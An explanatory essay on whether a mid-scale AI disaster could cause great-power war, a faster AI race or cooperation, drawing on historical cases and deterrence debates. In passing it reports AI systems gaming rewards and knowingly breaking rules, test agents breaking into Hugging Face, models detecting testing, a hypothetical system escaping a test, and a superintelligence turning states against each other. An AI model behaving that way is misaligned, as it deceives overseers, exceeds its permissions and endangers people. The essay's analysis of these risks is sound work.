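# Could a mid-scale AI disaster lead to great-power war or a faster AI arms race?

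## What the claim says, and the steps it depends on

In a mid-scale AI disaster, an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes or makes possible grave harm, such as mass deaths or the failure of vital services, but humanity can still recover. No such disaster has happened so far. People who worry about one are at least as concerned about its aftermath as about the immediate harm. Rival great powers (the states with the greatest military and economic reach, here mainly the United States, China and Russia) might respond with retaliation, war or a faster race to build stronger AI, any of which could make a later, irreversible catastrophe more likely. Others expect that a shared fright would lead the rivals to cooperate. Still others think that governments would deal with the incident as they deal with most accidents, and that little would change.

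Two ideas about AI recur throughout the dispute. The first is misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. A system can be misaligned without being malicious or conscious. Developers train many systems by reinforcement learning, in which a score, the "reward", stands in for what people want. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains that capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward, and that some knowingly break rules to get it. Its evidence includes an attack in July 2026, when AI agents being tested at the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack was a real case of harm caused by AI, but a small one. Developers can also see from training what a system does, but not why. Systems with very different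 goals can behave equally well in training and then act differently later, and the most advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them.

The other idea is the AI race, a competition in which states or companies speed up development for fear that a rival will get ahead. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most mental work at least as well as the most competent humans, or the superintelligence that might soon follow it. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop AGI. Rendall and colleagues, who think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, see three dangers in a race: the rival may win, the race may set off a war, and the competitors may skimp on safety until humans lose control of what they have built.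 The last danger links the race to misalignment, because a developer who expects to lose by waiting has a reason not to spend years looking for hidden faults.

### What counts as a mid-scale disaster

The closest thing to official definitions is in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states. It defines an "AI incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An incident is "serious" if it leads to a death or to a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure. An "AI disaster" is a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and "may test or exceed its capacity to cope" using its own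 resources.

"Use" in these definitions includes deliberate misuse, so a terrorist attack planned with an AI system counts, as does a malfunction. The OECD threshold is fairly low, since its definition of a disaster includes brief, local events. A threshold of mass deaths or the failure of vital services is higher, but it still covers everything from a regional blackout that kills hundreds to an engineered pandemic that kills tens of millions. Governments would probably not react to all of these in the same way.

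What they do probably depends on who seems to have caused the harm as well as on how many people died. Five kinds of disaster differ in this respect:

- An accident that harms only the developer's own country. An American company's system helps to run an American power grid, fails in midwinter, and people freeze. Foreign governments are onlookers, though they may still draw conclusions about how powerful the technology has become.
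- An accident that crosses a border. The same system, or copies of it, brings down hospitals and banks in a rival country, whose government now has to decide whether it really was an accident.
- Misuse by criminals or terrorists. A small group uses an AI model to help make a pathogen or to paralyse a water supply. The injured state will want to know whether another government helped or sheltered the group, and perhaps also why a foreign company let it have the model.
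- A deliberate attack by a state using AI. Here the AI system is a weapon, and the argument is over proof and over how hard to hit back.
- The failure of a military AI system. An autonomous vessel fires on a foreign ship without orders. It belongs to a navy, so the people on the other ship have every reason to think that the navy attacked them.

Researchers more often divide the dangers of AI into accidents, misuse and "structural" risks, in which a technology does harm by changing the wider environment. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) describes this scheme, which comes from the governance scholars Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe. All five kinds of disaster begin as an accident or as deliberate harm. The claim is that they would then also do structural harm, by changing relations between states in ways that lead to war or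 a faster arms race.

### Existential catastrophe and risk factors

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the underlying concept in 2002, and Toby Ord, also a philosopher, built his book *The Precipice* (2020) around it. The loss must be one that later generations could not repair. A disaster that killed most people alive would therefore not qualify if the survivors rebuilt, however serious it was. A worldwide tyranny that never ended could qualify even if it killed far fewer people.

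Ord also asked what makes such a catastrophe more likely without being one itself, an approach he took from public health. Public health researchers count deaths from heart disease and cancer, but they also study how much illness of all kinds smoking causes. The analogue of smoking is an existential risk factor, which Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe as a situation or event that may pose no existential risk directly but can raise the probability of an existential catastrophe or weaken people's ability to respond to one.

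Great-power war is Ord's leading example. Humanity might well recover from the war itself, but the war could push the combatants to use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to fund the invention of worse ones. Ord has guessed that eliminating great-power war this century might remove as much as a tenth of all existential risk. He puts the total risk at about one in six, so a tenth of it is more than a percentage point. These estimates are one careful person's judgements, without a body of data to support them.

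Rivalry between great powers can do harm even without a war. *Great power conflict*, a problem profile from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes three routes by which conflict could affect the long-term future: tension makes other dangers worse, a war could itself be an existential catastrophe, and a lesser war could reshape institutions and the balance of power for a very long time. The profile uses the Cold War to illustrate the first route. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, yet the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986, and the Soviet government kept developing biological weapons for decades after signing the convention that bans them. A faster AI race after a disaster would also follow the first route, even if no war broke out.

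*Existential risk factor*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, uses the term "existential security factor" for something that lowers the probability of existential catastrophe. A mid-scale AI disaster could turn out to be either a risk factor or a security factor. If it frightened governments into safety rules they would otherwise never have agreed to, it would lower existential risk on balance, despite the terrible harm to its victims.

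### From disaster to later risk

The claim has four steps. First, a disaster happens. Second, governments attribute it, meaning they decide, rightly or wrongly, which system, person, organisation or state caused it and whether anyone intended it. Third, states respond. Fourth, their response changes the probability of a later existential catastrophe.

An incident from the Cuban missile crisis, recounted by 80,000 Hours, shows that the middle steps can occur without a disaster to start them. On 27 October 1962, the pilot of an American U-2 reconnaissance plane made a navigation error near the North Pole and flew into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters carrying nuclear weapons took off to protect him. He noticed his mistake and left before the two sides met. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev later wrote to President Kennedy, "What is this, a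 provocation?" Khrushchev knew the plane was American but could only guess why it was there, and mistaking an accident for a deliberate act is as much a misattribution as blaming the wrong country. The episode is also slightly reassuring, because the escalation stopped before war.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) applies a chain of this type to a related question, whether smaller wars draw in the great powers. It multiplies the rate of smaller wars by the rate at which great powers get involved on opposing sides, the rate of escalation, and the share of cases in which de-escalation fails. Each factor is conditional on the ones before it, and the product shrinks quickly as steps are added. Three steps with a 30% chance each have a combined chance of less than 3%. This is a good reason to doubt any account in which an AI accident leads easily to a world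 war.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also understate the danger. Kempkey and colleagues warn that their pathways share causes and that they do not model how the pathways interact. Here, bad relations between Washington and Beijing would make a false accusation more likely, and would also make war more likely once somebody had made one. Multiplying the average probability of each step would therefore give too low a figure for the years when relations are bad and the danger is greatest.

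States could respond in many ways, but four are enough to carry the argument: war, a faster race, cooperation on AI safety, and no lasting change. Real events would mix them. Governments might sign an agreement and go on racing, or race for some years and then fight. For the sum to work, each possible future has to count once, under the response that does most to later risk. The existential risk after the disaster is then

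$$R_{\text{after}} = \sum_i P(i)\,R(i)$$

where $i$ runs over the four responses, $P(i)$ is the probability that the disaster leads to response $i$, and $R(i)$ is the probability of an existential catastrophe given that response.

Suppose the risk would be 10% without the disaster. This and the other numbers in the table are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Response | Probability (invented) | Existential risk given the response (invented) | Contribution, in percentage points |
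|---|---|---|---|
| War | 2% | 25% | 0.50 |
| Faster race | 38% | 14% | 5.32 |
| Cooperation | 20% | 5% | 1.00 |
| No lasting change | 40% | 10% | 4.00 |
| Total | 100% | | 10.82 |

The disaster has raised the risk from 10% to 10.82%. Swapping the probabilities of cooperation and a faster race, so that cooperation has 38% and a race 20%, lowers the total to 9.2% if everything else stays the same, so the disaster would make humanity safer. On these numbers, whether the disaster raises or lowers the risk depends on whether a race or cooperation is the likelier response. The effect changes direction almost exactly where the two are equally likely, at 29% each.

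That doesn't hold in general, because the result depends on how much each response changes the risk as well as how probable it is. If cooperation cut the risk only to 8%, because the agreements were weak or governments cheated on them, even the version in which cooperation is likelier would come out at 10.34%, above the baseline. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives some support for the ordering of the middle rows. It argues that a race amplifies the risks of advanced AI and that international coordination can reduce them, but nobody has measured the gaps between the rows.

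War contributes little to the total in the table because its probability is so small. The 25% risk assigned to it may also be too high. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century at between 0.05% and 2%, and the chance of some great-power war before 2050 at about one in three. Together, those guesses imply that a great-power war would directly cause an existential catastrophe at most about 6% of the time, so an extra 15 points would have to come largely from indirect effects, such as reckless weapons development during the fighting. Replacing 25% with 16% lowers the total only from 10.82% to 10.64%. The total is more sensitive to the probability of war. In the version where cooperation is more likely, raising that probability from 2% to a little over 7%, and lowering the probability of "no lasting change" to match, eliminates the benefit.

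Attribution does not have its own row because it affects the risk by changing the probabilities. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the injured government has a 10% chance of blaming a rival state, and that war follows in 15% of those cases and 0.5% of the others. The chance of war is then just under 2%. If the chance of blame doubles to 20%, the chance of war rises to 3.4%.

A serious AI disaster would also be evidence about how safe AI systems are, so sensible people might raise their estimates of existential risk whatever governments did next. It would be a mistake to count that increase as an effect of the disaster, because it corrects the baseline estimate. The claim is about what the disaster causes, so the fair comparison is with a world where AI systems are equally unsafe but no such disaster has happened.

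Writers on AI governance call such a disaster a warning shot if it makes a larger danger clear without being existential itself. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay on LessWrong, attributes the interest in warning shots to the large contrast between the harms of present systems and those of future ones, which leaves many people waiting for more evidence. Not every disaster would be a warning shot in this sense. If terrorists used an AI model to plan a massacre, governments would learn about terrorists, but possibly nothing about misalignment.

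Each of the four positions depends on a different row of the table. Those who fear war argue that a government that believes a rival has attacked it may retaliate before anyone can establish what happened. Those who fear a faster race argue that a disaster would demonstrate the technology's power without reducing the advantage of developing it first. In the game-theoretic model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a warning shot can even speed up the race. Those who expect cooperation think a "Chernobyl moment" would show rivals that they share a danger and give their leaders the political room to put safety ahead of speed. Those who expect governments to contain the incident reply that states regularly survive accidents and provocations, and that most wars have not started by accident, as 80,000 Hours concedes in its case for worrying about war.

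## The case that an AI disaster could start a war

An AI disaster could start a war in four ways, even if no leader wants one. A government could retaliate against the state it holds responsible. Public anger could push leaders to punish someone before investigators have finished. A state that has seen what a rival's AI can do could attack the rival's AI projects before they advance further. A third party could provoke two powers into fighting each other.

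### Retaliation and the pressure to punish

Suppose that a skilful cyberattack shuts down hospitals and water plants across several American states during a tense week over Taiwan, and hundreds of people die. Analysts find that an AI system did it, and that the system ran partly on Chinese servers. The system had escaped from a commercial test, but officials in Washington don't know that. They know that China has the means and a motive, and they fear that doing nothing would teach Beijing that it can launch such attacks without retaliation. So they respond with a cyberattack on Chinese ports. China's leaders know that they didn't order the first attack, so they see the American one as unprovoked and have the same reason to retaliate. Each government is defending itself based on what it knows, and after a few exchanges they are fighting over an attack that neither launched.

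Strategists often picture conflict between great powers as a ladder, with protests and sanctions on the low rungs and nuclear war at the top. Each rung gives both sides a chance to stop. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) warn that AI could let a crisis skip rungs. The three work at or with Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They think AI-backed "grey-zone" activity, meaning hostile acts that a state keeps below the level of open war, could turn a minor crisis into a major war. They also point out that nobody knows where states' red lines on AI lie. A government might not know how gravely its rival would take an attack on a data centre, or whether the rival regards AI companies and their scientists as lawful targets. The paper gives reasons for these worries about the future, but no case in which AI has had this effect.

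An injured government can usually wait before retaliating, because a blackout or an epidemic rarely destroys its ability to hit back a month later. This weakens the argument that retaliation would lead to war, unless the government has some reason to hurry, such as fear of a second wave.

Politics can also push a government to blame a country before the evidence is in. The public may demand to know who did it while investigators still have nothing solid, and an opposition politician may name a country that people already distrust. If the leader then promises to punish those responsible, he or she faces what political scientists call an audience cost, the political damage from backing down from a public threat. By the time the investigators report, clearing the suspect would be embarrassing, so the government could easily read an ambiguous finding as confirmation of that country's guilt.

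Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, recall that the September 11 attacks reversed the Bush administration's plan to reduce America's commitments abroad. A shock can evidently overturn a government's whole strategy. But this example doesn't show that shocks lead governments to attack the wrong country, since the Taliban government in Afghanistan was sheltering al-Qaeda.

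### The USS *Maine*

A better test is the explosion that destroyed the American battleship *Maine* in Havana harbour on the night of 15 February 1898, killing more than 260 people. Cuba was a Spanish colony three years into a revolt, and Washington had sent the ship after riots in Havana. Its captain, Charles Sigsbee, cabled that the public should suspend judgement until it heard more. Several New York newspapers blamed Spain anyway. In late March a US Navy court of inquiry concluded that a mine had set off the ship's magazines, but could not determine who had laid it. Spanish investigators thought the explosion had started inside the ship. By the end of April the two countries were at war.

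In 1976 a team under Admiral Hyman Rickover reexamined the evidence and judged an internal explosion more likely, perhaps from a coal fire beside a magazine. Later studies have disagreed. Nobody has produced solid evidence that the Spanish government ordered an attack, and Spain had good reason to avoid a war it would probably lose.

The false accusation that Spain destroyed the *Maine* was only one cause of the war. Many members of Congress already wanted to intervene in Cuba, where the Spanish army had forced rural people into camps and large numbers of them had died. On 11 April, President McKinley asked Congress for authority to end the fighting on the island. He didn't accuse Madrid of destroying the *Maine*, but cited the explosion as proof that Spain could not keep order in its own harbour. The disaster probably brought the war forward and made it much harder for a reluctant president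 to avoid. Without the Cuban revolt, the explosion would more likely have led to angry letters and a claim for compensation.

McKinley's reasoning would apply worryingly well to AI. A president could say that a state unable to control the AI systems on its territory was a danger to others, and demand access or a shutdown on that ground. He would not have to show that Beijing had ordered an attack.

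### Preventive strikes on AI projects

A disaster could lead to a preventive strike even if nobody blames the wrong country. Suppose an American company's system causes a disaster on American soil, and everyone accepts that it was an accident. China has lost nobody, but its leaders have seen how powerful the system is and may fear what the next version could do, in American hands or out of anyone's control.

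Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that states would go to war over AI. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. And it is hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear-armed rival to stop work that looks harmless. After a disaster, leaders would find it harder to call the danger fictional or the work harmless, but a strike would be no more likely to succeed and the target would still have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues still think a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly entering an "intelligence explosion", a rapid cycle in which AI systems build better AI systems.

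The best-known account of how such attacks might work is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They reason that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, and that a state that lost control of it would endanger them all. They therefore expect rivals to prefer sabotaging the project to waiting. The sabotage they describe ranges from covert operations that spoil training runs to, as a last resort, physical attacks that disable the infrastructure.

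Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, draws on their proposal and his own thinking to rank what China might do to an American project, from the mildest step to the most severe:

- cyberattacks on training runs and data centres
- sabotage that nobody can trace, for instance by secretly hiring local criminals to cut cables or damage grid connections
- frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers
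- conventional missile strikes on data centres and the power grid
- tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure
- nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across the continental United States

He thinks each step much less likely than the one before it.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend MAIM as stabilising in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that the race to superintelligence creates the urge to sabotage, which would exist even if nobody had written about MAIM. To manage that urge, they propose that states agree on a ladder of sabotage, discuss their red lines, let each other verify what they are building, and avoid protecting projects so heavily that rivals panic. A government that expected sabotage would then have less reason to rush for dominance. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War balance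 in which neither side dared attack because the other could retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that the mechanism is different, since MAIM disables a project before it can do harm rather than threatening retaliation afterwards.

### Unclear red lines and the risk of escalation

That difference is the source of most of the criticism. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argues that MAD works partly because a nuclear attack is an unmistakable line to cross. AI development has no such line to prompt a rival's response, because a company can add computing power and hand over research to its models gradually. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) similarly argues that stopping a project by force makes sense only if there is some level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence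 Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states probably can't observe each other's progress as reliably as MAIM requires.

Mazarr, who works with the American research institute RAND, is harsher in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He thinks the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks living under it would be dangerous, because each side would watch the other's laboratories with near-paranoid attention, never sure when the critical moment had come. He and two RAND colleagues had earlier warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". *Superintelligence Strategy* also assumes a sudden leap in power, whereas Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many uneven steps, none of which would give one side complete dominance.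 Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, goes further and cites the idea of a disarming strike as an example of the hype around military AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does have a red line, which they call "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without human help. They expect this process to take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to act. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. If talks fail, a state can use a small act of sabotage to signal that its rival has crossed a line.

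Ambiguous threats do sometimes deter, but the idea of sabotage as a message is much less convincing in the weeks after an AI disaster. A government whose AI systems have just failed catastrophically may not be able to tell a warning from another malfunction. Mistaking a malfunction for sabotage would be worse. If states have spent years threatening to break each other's AI projects, a government is likely to suspect sabotage whenever one breaks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage deters whether or not anyone can trace it. That may be true of deterring a project, but it doesn't help a government decide whether it has just been attacked.

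Tighter security after a disaster could also make war more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state which hardens its projects and dismisses demands for transparency would confirm its "belligerent intentions". But any sensible government would tighten security after a disaster, especially one that began with a stolen or escaped model. *Against racing to AGI* notes that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of ballistic attacks would be left to deter them, which it calls "dangerously unstable". An ordinary safety measure could therefore leave rival states with only the most extreme ways to stop a project.

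Nobody knows how likely any of this is. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers mutual threats of sabotage a possible default, but describes their stability as very uncertain. Delaney, who takes the idea seriously, roughly estimates a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he thinks it 60% likely that China would delay American development by at least six months through sabotage, and then 60% likely that the United States would back down. Together, these estimates imply about a 25% chance that sabotage works and about a 17% chance that China attacks but the United States does not back down. That more dangerous outcome would not always mean war, since the United States might simply continue in hardened data centres.

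### Catalytic war and Sarajevo

In a catalytic war, a third party provokes two powers into fighting each other. Cold War strategists worried that a smaller nuclear state might fire a missile that one superpower would blame on the other. With AI, such a provocation could take fewer resources. A terrorist group, or a state that would gain from a fight between Washington and Beijing, would need to cause real harm to one of them, plant evidence pointing to the other, and keep up the deception until the harmed side struck back.

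Little has been written about this possibility for AI. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI could help third parties deceive governments on a broad scale during a crisis. Kempkey and colleagues cite research finding that deepfakes could fake provocations between states and leave less time for decisions. The third party might even be an AI system. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who imagines a superintelligence that sends its own source code to foreign governments with a promise of world domination. This would require abilities far beyond those needed for a mid-scale disaster, but it shows that a misaligned system might have its own reasons to set states against each other.

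The assassination at Sarajevo is the obvious precedent for a small group setting off a great war. On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb, shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. The authorities arrested him within minutes and soon learned that the plotters had got their weapons in Serbia. On 13 July Friedrich von Wiesner, whom Vienna had sent to investigate, reported that Serbian officers and officials had helped the plotters, but that he had found no evidence that the Serbian government knew of the plot. Historians have since established that the head of Serbian military intelligence was deeply involved, but they still argue about how much the prime minister knew.

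Wiesner's report did not change Austria-Hungary's course, because most of its leaders had already settled on war and Germany had promised its support. The chief of the general staff had been urging war against Serbia for years, and the archduke had been one of the people holding him back until the assassination. Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum designed to be rejected on 23 July and declared war five days later. Russia, Germany, France and Britain had all entered the war by 4 August.

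The killing gave influential people in Vienna an occasion for a war they already wanted. It may still have been necessary for the war, because the crisis could have gone differently, or never come, if Princip had missed. It is an imperfect example of catalytic war, since the plotters wanted to free the South Slavs from Austrian rule and there is little sign that they meant to start a European war. It also weakens the hope that better forensics would prevent escalation, because Vienna went to war even though it had the killer and a careful report within about two weeks.

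### How smaller conflicts draw in the great powers

The United States in 1898 and Austria-Hungary in 1914 each chose to attack a weaker opponent, and in 1914 alliances drew in the great powers. In their paper on smaller wars, Kempkey and colleagues call this route "proxy escalation and alliance entrapment", and their most acute present-day example is the South China Sea. A clash between Chinese and Philippine vessels near Second Thomas Shoal could trigger the defence treaty between the Philippines and the United States. An AI disaster could lead to the same kind of escalation. If an autonomous Chinese patrol boat killed Filipino sailors, Manila could invoke the treaty, and Washington would have to choose between joining a fight and abandoning an ally.

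Kempkey and colleagues describe two less direct routes. Small wars can worsen relations among the great powers by shifting alliances, weakening norms and spreading disinformation. They are also testing grounds for AI weapons, which may speed up an arms race. The researchers think it "somewhat likely" that proxy escalation will make great-power war more probable as AI advances, but they stress that they are judging the direction of the change and that the increase may be small.

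The main evidence against Kempkey and colleagues is the Cold War, which produced dozens of proxy conflicts but no direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. American and Chinese troops did fight each other in Korea, which weakens this evidence for anyone who counts China as a great power at the time. Kempkey and colleagues reply that the danger was high and that people managed it, sometimes barely. American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. In a separate study of 58 cases in which a great power had committed itself to defend an ally, the commitment failed to prevent escalation 41% of the time. On this account, the superpowers avoided war because they had hours to decide, channels built up over decades, and enough distance from their proxies to disown them. AI could erode all of these, for instance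 if autonomous weapons hit the wrong target or events moved too fast for diplomats to respond, though it might also improve early warning.

### What would have to be true

Prior hostility matters most. The United States already had a quarrel with Spain, as Austria-Hungary had with Serbia, and factions in both the United States and Austria-Hungary wanted war. Kempkey and colleagues report that about 5% of pairs of states account for a disproportionate share of wars, and that arms races are most dangerous between countries that are already rivals. The United States and China are such a pair. By contrast, if a British company's AI system blacked out half of the United States, the US government would ask Britain, an ally, for engineers and compensation.

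The argument also depends on leaders believing that a rival has hostile intent, though not always that it intended the disaster. To retaliate, they have to believe that the rival meant to do harm, or at least, as with Spain and the *Maine*, that it is to blame for failing to prevent it. A preventive strike depends on what they believe the rival will do later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that American policymakers could lower the risk of preventive war by convincing adversaries that the United States would not use superior AI to trample them. Mazarr suggests that Washington and Beijing formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, although he doubts that promises would be enough on their own. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making AI infrastructure more resilient, so that a rival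 would have less to gain from attacking it. Mazarr also expects few future malicious uses of AI to come from other great powers. If he is right, governments that have experienced several such incidents might learn to suspect criminals first.

Leaders must also believe that they can act without suffering too much in return, and this is the weakest part of the argument. Spain and Serbia were tempting targets because they were weak, while China and the United States could destroy each other. War therefore seems more likely to begin with a disaster that Washington blamed on North Korea, or one that killed an ally's sailors, than with an open American attack on China. The exception is covert sabotage, because the government that orders it may expect to deny it and face few consequences. Austria-Hungary's leaders similarly hoped that their war against Serbia would stay small.

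## The case that an AI disaster would speed up the race

After an AI disaster, a government could decide that it needs better AI than its rivals, and soon. This seems more likely than war because it is far less dangerous for the leaders who choose it and mostly means doing more of what they are already doing. It may still seem strange, since people don't usually demand a bigger chemical plant after one explodes, but they might if they thought an enemy was building one too.

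### How a danger becomes a reason to race

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described how leaders turn a political problem into a matter of survival, a process they called securitization. A "securitizing actor", usually a leader or senior official, declares that a "referent object" faces an existential threat. The referent object may be a state, a nation, an economy or even humanity. Once an audience accepts the claim, the actor can take measures that would normally break the rules of politics, such as secrecy, emergency spending or conscription.

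A declaration that the audience rejects is only a "securitizing move". The theory does not require the threat to be real, and a real threat may never be securitized. Buzan and his co-authors thought a move was more likely to succeed if the speaker had authority and described a point of no return and a way out, and if the threat resembled things that people already feared. A hostile state with tanks easily fits these conditions, but a computer program that pursued the wrong goal does not, at least so far.

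Suppose that an AI model helps a small group make a pathogen that kills a hundred thousand Americans. The president could say that machines nobody fully understands threaten humanity. If his audience accepted that, the extraordinary measure would be a halt to AI development, which would have to cover American companies. He could instead say that hostile people with AI threaten the United States, and the measure would then be a crash programme to stay ahead of them. The response would depend on whom he described as threatened and by what.

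To get from "AI is dangerous" to "a rival's AI is dangerous, so ours must be stronger", an audience has to accept several further beliefs:

- The danger lies in who controls the AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress in September 2026 that it matters whether "the good guys or the bad guys" have it, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.
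- The rival will not stop. If nobody can verify a halt, stopping alone looks like surrender.
- Stronger AI protects people from AI. This is partly true in cybersecurity, where the skill that finds a flaw for an attacker can also find it for a defender. It is less true of a pathogen that is already spreading.
- Falling behind, even for a short time, would be disastrous.

A disaster caused by misalignment makes the first belief much harder to hold, because the "good guys" controlled the system, or thought they did. A leader could still argue that if careful American companies have such accidents, a careless foreign company will have worse ones. That fear is reasonable, but it supports stricter rules at home at least as well as it supports faster AI development.

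Critics of the theory, including the political scientist Thierry Balzacq, have complained that it doesn't clearly define the audience. For AI, the audience has at least three parts. Congress supplies money, companies build the systems, and local voters can block the data centres. A president may persuade one of these groups but not another.

### Why harm may not produce a backlash

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an immediate halt to the development of more capable general AI, asked in 2026 which disasters would lead governments to do something effective about superintelligence. They looked for an event that is likely to happen and would come early enough to act on. It should be visceral enough that people notice and remember it, sudden enough that they don't get used to it gradually, and surprising enough to change their minds. People must blame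 AI for it, whether or not AI was responsible. A workable policy should also be ready, with advocates in a position to push it.

Their remaining criterion, backlash, is the most directly relevant to the race. It requires the event to make people hostile to further AI development. A disaster could meet every other condition and still make governments want more AI, and the MIRI researchers think this is quite likely for most of the disasters they examined.

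An engineered pandemic would provoke a strong emotional reaction, but AI's role in it would be hard to prove. Investigators have still not settled where COVID-19 came from or where the 1918 influenza began, and showing that a chatbot gave a pathogen's makers essential help would be even harder. The chatbot's developer might not have kept the conversations, or might prefer to hide them. AI would probably also help design vaccines and screen orders for synthetic DNA. The researchers conclude that a pandemic would be a clear excuse to develop and adopt AI faster.

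*Will there be warning shots?* (2025), from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which also argues for a halt, imagines how AI companies might argue for speeding up after a disaster. They could say that the real danger had always been AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a system for pandemic defence. If a terrorist had tricked the model into helping, they could say that the model was too stupid to notice and that a more intelligent one would have refused. These arguments might persuade people because both are partly true.

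The MIRI researchers doubt that there would be any backlash against military AI. An estimated 80,000 American personnel use the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors to help find targets. Adding language models reportedly made targeting five times faster, on top of an earlier tenfold gain from image recognition. If a rival matched this, American officers would want to pull ahead again. The public might also want more military robots, since people who see machines destroyed in place of soldiers are likely to ask why their own army has so few. Ukraine reported nearly 24,500 missions by ground robots in the first quarter of 2026, and its General Staff credits robotic platforms with cutting casualties by up to 30%.

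An attack on infrastructure can cause great public alarm with little physical damage. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the south-eastern United States. The company shut down the pipeline, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House became involved, although the attackers had never touched the pipeline's controls. After a similar attack using AI, the MIRI researchers expect people to demand AI for defence. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, argued for this use in 2025 after attackers used Claude in a hacking campaign. It said the abilities that helped the attackers also made Claude crucial for cyber defence. The researchers add that if a hostile state attacked infrastructure during a wider crisis, the public would direct most of its anger at that state rather than at the technology.

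MIRI has an interest in this conclusion because it wants governments to act now without waiting for a disaster, and the researchers reasoned from examples, not measurements of public opinion. They also say a backlash could still come if attacks kept succeeding despite AI-assisted defences and people stopped believing that more AI was the cure. *Will there be warning shots?* suggests that politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could also use a small AI disaster to get a ban. American officials who already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq used the shock of the September 11 attacks to do it, although Iraq was largely unrelated to the attacks. If this account is right, the response depends heavily on who has a plan ready, and in 2026 the people with plans and budgets for more AI had far more power than the people with plans for a ban.

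### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It weighed 84 kilograms and did little except transmit a radio signal, but a rocket that could put it into orbit could also carry a warhead to the United States. President Eisenhower, who had secret photographs of Soviet territory from U-2 flights, told reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". Much of Congress and the press disagreed. In November the Soviets put a dog into orbit, and in December the American satellite rocket, Vanguard, exploded on its launch pad.

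Within a year, the Defense Department had created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (February 1958), Congress had established NASA (July), and the National Defense Education Act (September) had committed about a billion dollars over four years to student loans and to the teaching of science, mathematics and languages. The National Science Foundation's annual budget more than tripled, from about $40 million to $134 million. NASA's grew from about $330 million in the 1959 fiscal year to nearly $6 billion in 1966, more than 4% of all federal spending.

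The missile build-up is more worrying. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 warning of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet intercontinental missiles to between 10 and 25, and the true number was probably lower. Although the gap did not exist, the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union then built more missiles of its own.

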